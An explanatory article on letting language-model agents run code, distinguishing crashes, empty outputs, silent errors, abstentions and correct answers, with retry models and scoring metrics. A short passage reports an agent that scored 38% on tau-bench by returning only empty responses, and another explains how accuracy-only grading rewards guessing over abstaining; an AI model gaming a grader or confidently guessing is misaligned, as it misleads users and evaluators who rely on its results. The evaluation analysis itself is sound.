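# Code Execution in Language-Model Agents: Fewer Empty Outputs, and What Happens to Correctness

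## What is the difference between an empty, a failed, a wrong and a correct output?

Code execution, in artificial intelligence, means letting a language model run the programs it writes and read the results before it answers. A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Much of that text was code, so the model can write programs as well as prose, but it cannot run them by itself. In a single pass, the model is called once and must produce an answer or a program without running anything. Someone who asks for a figure this way gets either a number that the model generated like any other text or an untested program.

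A code interpreter is a tool that runs the model's code and returns the output or the error message. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a typical arrangement, in which the code runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer) and the result goes back to the model within the same request. The interpreter does not run automatically for every question. Claude uses it for data analysis and long calculations but answers simple arithmetic directly, so a model with access to an interpreter may not have used it for a particular answer.

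In Anthropic's format, the model receives whatever the program printed, any error text, and a return code, which is 0 if the program ran to its end and another number if it did not. If a program uses a variable it never defined, the model receives an empty printout, a "NameError" message and the return code 1. These results don't indicate whether a printed figure answers the user's question.

An interpreter is more useful when the model can return to it. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) distinguishes an assistant, which takes an instruction and returns an answer while a human controls the steps, from an agent, which chooses its own sequence of actions and keeps interacting with a digital environment. An agent that mostly runs code works in a loop. It writes a program, runs it, reads the result, and then either revises the program or submits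 an answer. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a model whose code fails "can keep rewriting and running that code until it succeeds", where "succeeds" means only that the code runs.

### One question, five endings

Suppose someone asks Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, by how many percentage points female unemployment exceeded male unemployment in Greece in 2024. Eurostat (2026) defines the unemployment rate as the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed, where the labour force is everyone aged 15 to 74 who either has work or is unemployed. On that definition, the rate was 12.775% for women and 8.0% for men, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a set of OECD series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. The correct answer is therefore 4.8 percentage points, which is also the gap that the Greek newspaper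 To Vima reported from Eurostat's figures.

Suppose the agent's first program looks up Greece under the code GR. Eurostat's code for Greece is EL, so the program finds no matching row and stops with an error. With only a single pass, the user gets a crash and no answer. An agent can read the error message, correct the code and run the program again.

An empty output contains no answer, though the program may have run and printed something. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of how to score a data-analysis system, describes an output that held only a preview of the data, from which the scoring software could extract nothing. A programmer would care whether the program failed or ran without producing an answer, but the person who wanted the unemployment gap has no number in either case.

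The program may also compute the 4.8 correctly but fail to deliver it in a usable form. Often other software has to read the result, which must then follow an agreed form, such as a certain file name or a JSON object (a standard text format with labelled fields). The stated rules on form are the output contract. If the agent prints a friendly sentence where the contract requires a JSON object, the receiving software can't read the result. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, a test of one model on thirty Eurostat questions, counted 13 such failures among 90 runs that allowed a single attempt. An output can also be unusable because it contains too many numbers. In one case from *Grading the Grader*, there were 41 candidate figures where the scoring software needed one. Crashes, empty outputs and unreadable formats all count as non-delivery, because the system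 has delivered nothing usable.

A third ending is the abstention, an explicit statement that the answer cannot be determined. For example, Anthropic's sandbox has no internet access, so a program inside it cannot query Eurostat. If the user has not uploaded the table and the agent has no other way to get it, the accurate reply is that the agent cannot obtain the figure.

Now suppose that the agent has the table and uses the right country code, but selects people aged 15 to 24 when the question was about people aged 15 to 74. In the FRED series, the 2024 rate in Greece was 23.95% for young women and 20.975% for young men. The program subtracts one from the other and prints 3.0 percentage points. It runs without an error, the format and unit are right, and the gap is believable. This is a silent error, which Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) define in *Fail Loudly* as a plausible but incorrect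 output that arrives without an explicit indication of failure. The wrong country code stopped the program because the table has no row for GR, but the program runs with the wrong age code because the table has a row for young people.

There are many rows like that. *Unemployment by sex and age*, an outline of Eurostat's annual unemployment table, lists seven age groups and three units (percentage of the labour force, percentage of the total population, and thousands of persons). That makes 21 combinations for each sex in each country and year, and only one of them answers the question. The unit alone can change the figure greatly. In Eurostat's *Unemployment statistics and beyond* (2023), unemployed people aged 15 to 24 made up 16.6% of the EU's labour force of that age in 2021, but only 6.5% of all people of that age, because so many of the others were studying and not looking for work.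 People can confuse these figures too, and Eurostat warns readers of its news releases not to mistake the youth unemployment rate for the share of all young people without a job.

The fifth ending is the right number, 4.8 percentage points. The unit matters because the women's rate was also about 60% higher than the men's, so "60%" would describe the same two figures accurately but would be the wrong answer to a question about percentage points. Necula counts an answer as exactly correct only if the program ran and produced valid output, and the dataset, filters, shape of the result, values and unit were all right.

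### What each ending costs the user

A user who receives an error message or a blank file knows at once that there is no answer, and mostly loses the time it takes to run the request again, look the figure up by hand or ask somebody else. A user who receives "3.0 percentage points" has no reason to suspect an error. The figure may go into a briefing, where it understates the Greek gap by more than a third, and a colleague may then use it to compare Greece with other countries. For this reason Necula considers silent errors in official statistics more consequential than visible crashes. Yan and colleagues describe the same danger inside a long analysis, where a missing file interrupts the work but a wrong intermediate figure is carried into every later computation.

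At least in this example, the user could not reliably catch the error by asking whether the number looks reasonable. Using the wrong age group makes the Greek gap look too small in 2024, but it would have made the gap look too large in 2021, at 10.25 points against a true 7.6 in the same FRED series, so no rule of thumb would correct it. The youth gap for 2023 was just under 5.0 points, so a program that got both the age group and the year wrong would have landed within about 0.2 points of the right answer for 2024, closer than the program that made only one of those mistakes.

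Asking the same agent again is also a weak test of correctness. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, found that a model's wrong repairs were nearly identical across five runs at the same task. The agent had misread the request in the same way each time. Looking up statistics is a different task, but there too, five runs that all return 3.0 may repeat the same mistake.

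An empty output can be worse than a wrong one. A blank file an hour before a deadline can do more harm than a slightly wrong figure that nobody relies on, and a silent error does little harm to a user who checks everything. But to check the 3.0, the user has to read the program or open the Eurostat table, which is a good part of the work they hoped to hand over.

An abstention takes about as much time as a crash but is more useful, because a user who reads "I have no access to the table" can upload the table. An abstention can also be mistaken. An agent that has the table but says the gap is impossible to determine has failed, although it hasn't misled anyone about the size of the gap. Evaluators should therefore record abstentions as delivered statements, in their own category. Counting them as crashes would give a system the same mark for clearly explaining what is missing as for breaking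 down.

### Counting the endings

Three measures summarize the results on a set of tasks. The completion rate is the share of all tasks for which the system delivers a usable result, right or wrong. Overall accuracy is the share of all tasks that it answers correctly, so a task without a delivered answer counts as not correct. Conditional accuracy is the share of delivered results that are correct. An invented set of twenty runs on questions like the Greek one shows how much the three can differ.

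| Ending | Runs | Result handed in? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or empty output | 4 | No | No |
| Unreadable format | 2 | No | No |
| Abstention | 1 | A statement, but no figure | No |
| Silent error | 5 | Yes | No |
| Right number | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The completion rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Overall accuracy is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and conditional accuracy is 8 out of 13, or about 62%. The abstention does not count as a completion because it contains no result, or as a non-delivery because the user received a reply.

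Suppose an interpreter enables all six runs that delivered nothing to produce a number. The completion rate rises to 95% whether or not those numbers are right. If all six are right, overall accuracy rises to 70%. If all six are for the wrong population, overall accuracy stays at 40%, conditional accuracy drops to about 42%, and the user gets six additional wrong but believable figures instead of six visible failures.

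An agent that rarely returns nothing can still often be wrong. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-science agent that runs its code and repeatedly checks its own work, had scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent had returned a normal-looking wrong result. It returned nothing on only 84 of the 1,054 tasks from which those runs came.

In one case in *Grading the Grader*, fixing a crash turned a failed output into one that ran but didn't match the reference answer. The task was to compute a p-value, a standard measure of how surprising the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. The system's program printed 0.006 and then crashed on a later line. The system rewrote the program, which then ran without crashing, but it made the same statistical choice and got 0.006 again. The reference answer was 0.012, exactly twice as much. *Grading the Grader* calls 0.006 statistically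 defensible, so this is a milder mistake than picking the wrong age group, but the repair still fixed only the crash and not the mismatch. When code execution reduces the number of crashes and unreadable outputs, do those tasks end in correct answers, abstentions or silent errors?

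## How does running code turn failed attempts into finished results?

A model that writes a program in a single pass has to guess everything the program depends on, such as the column names in a table, the functions in a library and the folder that holds the file. One wrong guess often stops the program and leaves the user with nothing. An interpreter lets the model correct such guesses before it submits anything. The model can try again after a crash, leave the arithmetic to the program, read error messages, keep intermediate results from one step to the next, look at the real files before using them, and check that its output file exists. Researchers added these abilities to language-model systems over several years, starting with the crudest, which is to discard a program that fails and try another.

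### Trying again

*Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Such a system writes the query piece by piece and can keep several candidates, ranked by the probability it assigns them. Execution-guided decoding runs the candidates, sometimes before they are complete, and replaces any that crash or return an empty table with the next most probable candidate.

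One question was how long Joyce Jacobs had portrayed her character. The system's first query searched for her name in the "character" column, where it did not occur, so the result was empty. With execution guidance, the system searched the "actor" column instead and found the answer.

On WikiSQL, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia, the method cut the best system's execution errors from 10.70% of queries to 0.01% and raised its accuracy from 78.4% to 83.8%. Only about half of the queries that had failed became correct, while the rest ran but gave wrong answers. On a set of flight questions that needed more complicated queries, execution errors fell by 4.2 percentage points and accuracy rose by only 0.9.

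An empty table can be the correct result, as when a question asks which EU countries have an unemployment rate above 50%. For this reason, *SeqGenSQL* (2020), a later system of the same kind, dropped only the queries that crashed. This helped little, because only about 30 of its predictions on the development data had an execution error that another candidate could fix.

### Leaving the arithmetic to the program

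*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a program instead of a prose solution. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes a line that multiplies 5 by 3 and another that subtracts the product from 23, and Python calculates that she has $8 left.

The interpreter hardly matters when the numbers are small. To test larger ones, Gao and colleagues took a set of school maths problems and replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The accuracy of Codex, the OpenAI model they used, fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in prose, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 questions they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large number, so the model had mostly understood the problem and then miscalculated.

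A model that miscalculates in prose still gives an answer, so for calculations the interpreter improves correctness more than completion. When a task involves large amounts of data, it can improve both. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 240 simulated errands, such as buying everything on a shopping list from several stores while using up gift cards and spending as little cash as possible. The main group of tasks took an average of 88 calls to the stores, calendars and other services. GPT 5.4 solved 18.6% of the tasks when it had to make each call separately and read each result, and 71.5% when it could write programs that looped over the calls and filtered the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved less, from 67.9% without programs to 82.8% with them.

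None of this helps if the program computes the wrong thing. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program". In the Greek youth gap case, Python did the subtraction correctly but for the wrong age group.

### Reading what came back

In the systems of 2018 and 2022, the model did not receive the results of running its code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) added the result to the model's input and asked for a revision. One of their examples asks which customers have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first query joined the two conditions with OR, so it returned customers with either. The second used AND, which required a single order to have both statuses, and it returned an empty table. The model then explained this query step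 by step, identified that no order could meet both conditions, and wrote a third query that selected the two groups of customers separately and kept those in both.

No program crashed in that example, so the model had no error message to use and instead compared the result with the question. In two of the experiments, the models also had unit tests, which pair sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. When GPT-3.5 translated programs from C++ to Python, 38% of the successful repairs fixed runtime errors. The share was 31% when GPT-4 solved short Python problems. In the remaining repairs, the first program ran but gave the wrong output, which a test caught. Someone who asks for an unemployment figure doesn't usually supply tests, and without them the agent gets no such warning.

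Error messages are most useful when the model has made something up or misremembered it. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) describes a class of mistakes that appear only when the code runs, in which grammatically correct code misuses a library or refers to something that does not exist. *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) gives examples from gdspy, a Python library for drawing chip layouts. The models called functions such as "Ellipse", which gdspy does not have, and Python stopped with an "AttributeError". A wrong column name fails in much the same way. If the program looks up "rate" in a table whose column is called "value", the error message contains "rate", and the agent can then list the real columns and pick the right one.

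Some errors come from the machine's setup rather than the program's logic. GPT-4o's most frequent error in the gdspy experiment, with 26 occurrences, came from trying to open a viewer window on a machine that had no display. The study attributes this largely to a prompt that did not describe the machine. In a single pass, that one line would have left the user without a drawing that might have been fine. An agent can delete the line and run the rest. Missing libraries cause similar errors. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of optimisation problems, reproduces the message "No module named 'ortools'". An agent that receives this message can rewrite the program without that library.

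### Working in steps

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which every action an agent takes on its environment is a piece of Python code. Agents at the time mostly acted by writing tool calls as text or JSON objects. Each piece of code can call several tools, loop over a list and store results, and the agent receives the output or error before it writes the next piece.

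The main comparison covered 17 models and 82 tasks, including travel planning and financial calculations, with at most ten turns per task. GPT-4-1106-preview, the strongest model tested, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also averaged fewer turns, 5.5 compared with more than 7.5 for the other formats. Code was the best or tied for best format for 12 of the 17 models.

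The experiment compared formats. All three kinds of agent could act, see the result and act again, so the result is not evidence for running code over not running it, though people sometimes read it that way. The agent could also keep submitting answers until one was right or it had used its ten turns, which is possible only when whoever runs the task already knows the answer.

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, later ran the missing comparison on the same benchmark with seven newer models. Code written in a single pass solved 62% of the tasks on average, and code revised with execution feedback for up to five rounds solved 74%. The agent revised a program only when it raised an error. In one of their examples, a program passes "-pool" to a hotel-booking function as if it were a valid preference. That program would run without an error, so the agent would not revise it.

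**Keeping intermediate results.** A persistent interpreter keeps data in memory between steps. If the agent loads and cleans the Eurostat table in its first step, it can use that table to subtract the two rates in its second. If the interpreter restarts at each step, the table is lost and the second program crashes. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports 1,213 errors with an interpreter that restarted each time and 91 with a persistent one.

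An agent that loses its intermediate results can also use up its budget recomputing them. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work with a persistent interpreter, then gave it one that cleared its variables between steps. The agent had to inspect items with hidden properties and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. It reached 61% of the best possible value, compared with 77% when the interpreter kept its variables, and used 4.4 times as much text because it kept rebuilding its table of items. With a limit of 25 tool calls per step, it could no longer rebuild the table in one step, and the value it reached fell to 7%, compared with 66% with a persistent interpreter. It made 681 inspections per task but saw only about 26 different items.

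That agent had learned to rely on persistence, and other agents need it less. In tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT 5.4 rose from 71.5% to 80.0% when it used a system that kept variables and let the agent look up tools as it worked. In that system, 61% of its code steps depended on an earlier step. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better without the system, scoring 84.2% compared with 82.9% with it.

**Looking before using.** An agent can print the entries in the country column of the Eurostat table before it writes the real program. It sees EL and no GR, so it avoids the mistake that would have crashed the program. If it prints the age column too, it sees the separate rows for young people. Inspection is therefore one of the few mechanisms here that can prevent a silent error as well as a crash, though the agent still has to choose the right row. When Mao and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini look up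 tool descriptions and examine returned objects as it worked, its score rose from 61.3% to 68.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 71.9% to 72.8%, well within the variation between runs.

**Checking the output.** Suppose the output contract asks for a file called result.json with the gap under the key "gap_pp". After writing the file, the agent can reopen it with two more lines of code and see whether it is in the wrong folder or uses the key "gap" instead. Such a check could catch some of the kinds of format failure that Necula counted in single-attempt runs. *Flowco* (2025), a system for building data analyses, does something similar automatically. It compares each step's output with the type the step should produce, sends any mismatch back to the model along with the step's requirements, and allows three repair attempts before offering the user a broader repair. These checks don't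 test whether the number is correct, so a file can pass whether it contains 3.0 or 4.8.

### How far retrying alone can go

To estimate the effect of retrying, suppose the agent learns nothing from its crashes. Each attempt crashes with probability c, runs but gives a wrong answer with probability w, and gives the right answer with probability r, so c + w + r = 1. The agent submits the first program that runs and makes at most k attempts.

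It delivers nothing only if all k attempts crash, which has probability c^k. The probability of delivery is therefore 1 − c^k.

To be right on the second attempt, the agent must crash once and then succeed, which has probability cr. To be right on the third it must crash twice first, which has probability c²r, and so on. Adding up all k possibilities gives

r(1 + c + c² + … + c^(k−1)) = r(1 − c^k)/(1 − c).

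The same sum with w in place of r gives the probability of delivering a wrong answer. Conditional accuracy, the probability of delivering a right answer divided by the probability of delivering any answer, is r/(1 − c), or r/(r + w), which does not depend on the budget k.

For an agent with c = 0.5, w = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the numbers are:

| Retry budget | Delivered | Right | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
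|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 35% | 52.5% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

With three attempts instead of one, the agent finishes 37.5 more tasks out of every hundred, getting 15 of them right and 22.5 wrong. Right and wrong answers grow by the same factor because a program only has to run to be accepted, whether or not its answer is correct. Even with unlimited attempts, overall accuracy cannot rise above 40%.

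Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument for any check that sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Repeating the attempt until something passes cannot make a passing answer more likely to be correct. They found this limit even with unit tests, which are a much stricter check than whether the program ran. When they also penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. The agent in the table does worse. If a wrong figure harms the user as much as a right one helps, each hundred tasks leave the user 10 points down with one attempt and 17.5 down with three.

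### When the retry model is wrong

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, with the same three probabilities each time. An agent that reads "No module named 'ortools'" and avoids the library is less likely to crash on its next attempt, so it should deliver more often than the formula predicts. Experiments would have to measure how much of the gain comes from error messages and how much from the extra attempts.

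Agents can also get stuck, because each further repair attempt tends to help less. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) measured this decline for 18 models on short programming problems and fitted an exponential decay, E₀e^(−λt), where t is the attempt number and λ is the rate at which the benefit shrinks. The benefit halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which is about half an attempt for GPT-3.5-turbo (λ = 1.33) and one and a half for Qwen2.5-coder (λ = 0.46). Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn propose starting fresh at that point by deleting the conversation and giving the model only the original problem.

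Starting fresh makes an agent's attempts more independent, but the model may still misread the question the same way each time, as the repeated wrong repairs in *Confident and Wrong* suggest. In the extreme case, an agent with c = 0.5 might crash every time on half of its tasks and never on the others, so retrying would produce no additional finished results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with correlations between errors, which it estimates from a pilot run.

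The WikiSQL experiment is a rough test of the claim that conditional accuracy stays the same. Before execution guidance, 89.3% of queries ran without an error and 78.4% were right, so about 88% of those that ran were right. Afterwards, nearly all ran and 83.8% were right. Conditional accuracy fell by four points, although the retry model predicts no change, probably because the questions that had caused errors were harder than the rest.

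The other assumption is that the agent stops at the first program that runs. If it questions its answer, as in the example of the customers with two orders, it can correct a wrong result, which can raise conditional accuracy, but it can also spoil a right one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when a second attempt is worth making. Suppose a checker flags 100 answers, 60 wrong and 40 right. If retrying fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones, the agent gains 12 correct answers and loses 12. In the study's test on 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer with its retry gained 8 correct answers. The best policy, which used further evidence to choose between the original answer and the retry, gained 15 and raised accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

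## How should completeness and accuracy be measured together?

One multiplication connects the completion rate with the two kinds of accuracy:

overall accuracy = completion rate × conditional accuracy

If C of N tasks end in a right answer and W in a wrong one, the completion rate is (C + W)/N and conditional accuracy is C/(C + W). Their product, C/N, is the share of all tasks that end in a right answer. For the retrying agent with three attempts, that is 0.875 × 0.40 = 0.35. The share that end in a wrong answer is the completion rate × (1 − conditional accuracy), which is 0.875 × 0.60 = 0.525 for this agent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of eleven models on multiple-choice questions, uses the same formulas and warns that conditional accuracy "must always be read together with coverage", its term for the completion rate.

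Conditional accuracy, the share of delivered results that are correct, ignores missing outputs, so an agent that delivers one result in a hundred tasks and gets it right scores 100%. Overall accuracy includes missing outputs but doesn't distinguish them from errors, since a blank and a wrong figure both count as zero.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Their completion rates were therefore 48% and 99%, and their conditional accuracies (the share of attempted answers that were correct) were about 46% and 24%. A ranking by overall accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times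 as many wrong answers.

### How good are the additional results?

When an interpreter raises the completion rate, the user wants to know how many of the additional results are right. A simple estimate is

accuracy of newly completed tasks = (change in overall accuracy) / (change in completion rate)

For the retrying agent, going from one attempt to three gives 15/37.5, or 40%. For execution guidance on WikiSQL, the result is about half.

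The formula is exact if adding the interpreter doesn't change whether any earlier answer is right. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with an interpreter and 60 without one, and gets 50 right instead of 40. The formula gives an accuracy of 10/20, or 50%, on the 20 newly completed tasks. But if the agent with the interpreter also got five previously correct answers wrong, then 15 of the 20 new answers must be right, or 75%. If it instead corrected five earlier mistakes, only 5 of the 20 are right, or 25%. The totals are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator can distinguish the cases only by comparing the two versions of the agent task by task.

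The same caution applies to the SimpleQA figures. The older model answered 51 more questions per hundred and got 2 more right, a ratio of about 4%. But each model probably gets some questions right that the other doesn't, so 4% is not the accuracy of any particular set of answers.

In theory, additional answers are also likely to be poor when the model has learned nothing new. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) considers a model that thinks for longer without receiving new information. If m possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the model holds I bits of information about which is right, the share of questions it answers correctly can't exceed (I + 1)/log₂ m. With 1,024 possible answers and one bit of information, the limit is 2/10, or 20%. If the model answers 90% of such questions, it therefore answers at least 70%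 of the full set incorrectly.

Thinking for longer cannot give a model the figures in a table it has never seen. An agent that opens the table gets new information, so this limit does not apply to it. An agent that learns only that its last program crashed falls between these cases, because it has learned something about the program but perhaps nothing about the answer.

### Conditional accuracy can fall when nothing gets worse

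Agents usually fail to deliver a result more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Without an interpreter, the system delivers results on 80% of the easy tasks, and 70% of those results are correct. It delivers results on 20% of the hard tasks, and 30% of those are correct. With an interpreter, it delivers a result on every task, and its accuracy stays at 70% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones.

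| | Delivered | Right | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without interpreter, easy | 48 | 33.6 | 14.4 | 70% |
| Without interpreter, hard | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 30% |
| **Without interpreter, all** | **56** | **36** | **20** | **64%** |
| With interpreter, easy | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| With interpreter, hard | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| **With interpreter, all** | **100** | **54** | **46** | **54%** |

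(The decimals are averages over many such sets of tasks.)

Conditional accuracy falls by ten points, even though the system did not get worse at any kind of task. This measure is an average over the delivered results, and hard tasks made up 8 of the 56 results before but 40 of the 100 afterwards. This is a composition effect, in which an average changes because the mix of cases changes. It probably also explains why conditional accuracy fell on WikiSQL.

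Someone who compares only 64% with 54% could conclude that the interpreter made the model more careless. Conditional accuracy will also be misleadingly high for a system that crashes on everything difficult, so fixing the crashes will seem to make the system worse.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by calculating conditional accuracy on only the tasks that both versions completed. In the example, that is 64% before and after, because the 56 earlier results did not change. If it had dropped to 55%, the interpreter would have made the system less accurate on tasks it could already complete. The comparison also doesn't require evaluators to decide in advance which tasks are hard, which they often can't do.

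The composition effect explains the fall in conditional accuracy, but the additional mistakes can still do harm. Wrong answers rise from 20 to 46, so a user who trusts the system relies on more than twice as many.

### What a wrong answer costs

Whether adding the interpreter is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and an empty output scores 0. The interpreter adds 18 right answers and 26 wrong ones, so it raises the total score only if 18 > 26λ, or λ is below about 0.69. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (λ = 1), the total falls from 36 − 20 = 16 to 54 − 46 = 8, even though overall accuracy rises by half.

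The general rule follows from the accuracy of the newly completed tasks. If a share m of them is right, each new result is worth m − λ(1 − m) on average. This is positive only when

m > λ/(1 + λ)

For λ = 1, more than half of the new results must be right, and for λ = 4, more than 80%. In the example, m is 18/44, or about 41%.

The average doesn't show how much the results differ between easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the interpreter adds 8.4 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is below 2.3. On hard tasks, it adds 9.6 right answers and 22.4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.43. An agent that could recognise the hard tasks and leave them all blank would have 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, for a total of 24 at λ = 1. That total is higher than either version's in the table, even though the agent would have fewer right answers than the version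 that delivers everything.

Of the two SimpleQA models, the older one gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred questions. A user should therefore prefer it only if λ is below about 0.04, meaning that one right answer makes up for more than about 25 wrong ones.

Blanks can also do harm. If each one carries a penalty of ε, filling the 44 blanks avoids 44ε in penalties, and the condition becomes 18 + 44ε > 26λ. With ε = 0.2, the break-even λ rises from 0.69 to about 1.03. A team that needs some figure by noon may therefore reasonably accept a system that a statistics office should reject. The harm from errors varies just as much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

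### Scoring that rewards guessing

Benchmarks that report only overall accuracy set λ to zero, so a model should never abstain. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a very poor guess is better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under any grading that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else. In an example from OpenAI's article on the research, a model that answers every birthday question with "September 10" is right about once in 365 times, so it scores higher than a model that always abstains.

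Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which agents repair software and are graded only on whether the repair passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions a fair answer with an invented detail might still score higher than an honest abstention. Developers choose among models partly by these scores, so guessing can persist even if nobody wants it.

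Agents have the same incentive when a task leaves out something they need. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), the agent can stop and ask, which uses up turns, or guess, which may earn credit. Most current scoring makes guessing at least as good as asking. Outcome scoring can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* cites an audit in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and beat GPT-4o. The grader accepted any result that matched the expected one, regardless of how the agent reached it.

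One remedy, long used in school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p > L/(1 + L). This is the same threshold as for newly completed tasks, with L in place of λ. To make models answer only when they are more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

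Whether to tell the model the scoring rule is a harder question. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that each question should state its rule, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before answering, does not disclose its rule because it measures how the products behave as sold. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. A product can score badly under a hidden penalty because its makers chose a different trade-off, even if it would have followed the rule if told.

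The 2026 paper also shows why accuracy scores discourage caution. In its experiment, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the model submitted the first one, and otherwise it abstained. With all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), this reduced wrong answers but also lost some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

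Some benchmarks now penalise mistakes as a matter of course. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models, without tools, and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

which amounts to setting λ = 1. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored exactly 0 and taken fourth place, so a penalised score can also mislead if it appears alone.

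Models have improved greatly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version that drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it still answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

### One name, different measures

A report could describe even that 12% in several ways. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, which gives about 57%. A third possible figure, the share of delivered answers that were wrong, is about 13% if few answers were partly correct. All three calculations are valid, so 12% in one study and 57% in another might describe the same results.

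The term "task success" is easier to misread. *DSBench* (2024) gave agents 74 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. Its "Task Success Rate" is the share of competitions in which the agent built a model and produced a submission file without bugs within a fixed number of steps. A file of bad predictions therefore counts as a success. *DSBench* measures quality separately by scoring each file on a scale from a baseline result to the best known one and averaging the scores over the competitions.

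With GPT-3.5, OpenAI's Code Interpreter had a success rate of 16.22% (12 files), twice the 8.11% (6 files) of the open-source agent framework AutoGen, but their quality scores were similar, at 6.52 and 6.02. *DSBench* infers that the models built with Code Interpreter were worse. If a missing file scores zero, the average quality per file produced was about 40 for Code Interpreter and 74 for AutoGen. The composition effect could also explain this difference, since Code Interpreter's additional files may have come from harder competitions. Comparing the systems only on competitions that both finished would help distinguish these explanations, though the result would be unreliable because AutoGen produced only six files.

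*DatawiseAgent* (2025) still uses the term "task success" for how often an agent produces a file, not how accurate the results are. It reports task success above 90% on the same competitions, but quality scores only somewhat above 40.

The term "execution accuracy" causes the reverse confusion. In tests of database queries, it usually means the share of queries whose results match the reference answer, but it sounds like the share of programs that run. Spider 2.0-Lite, a benchmark in the survey by Testini and colleagues, uses it as the only measure. ScienceAgentBench, from the same survey, avoids the problem by reporting a "valid execution rate" and a "success rate" separately.

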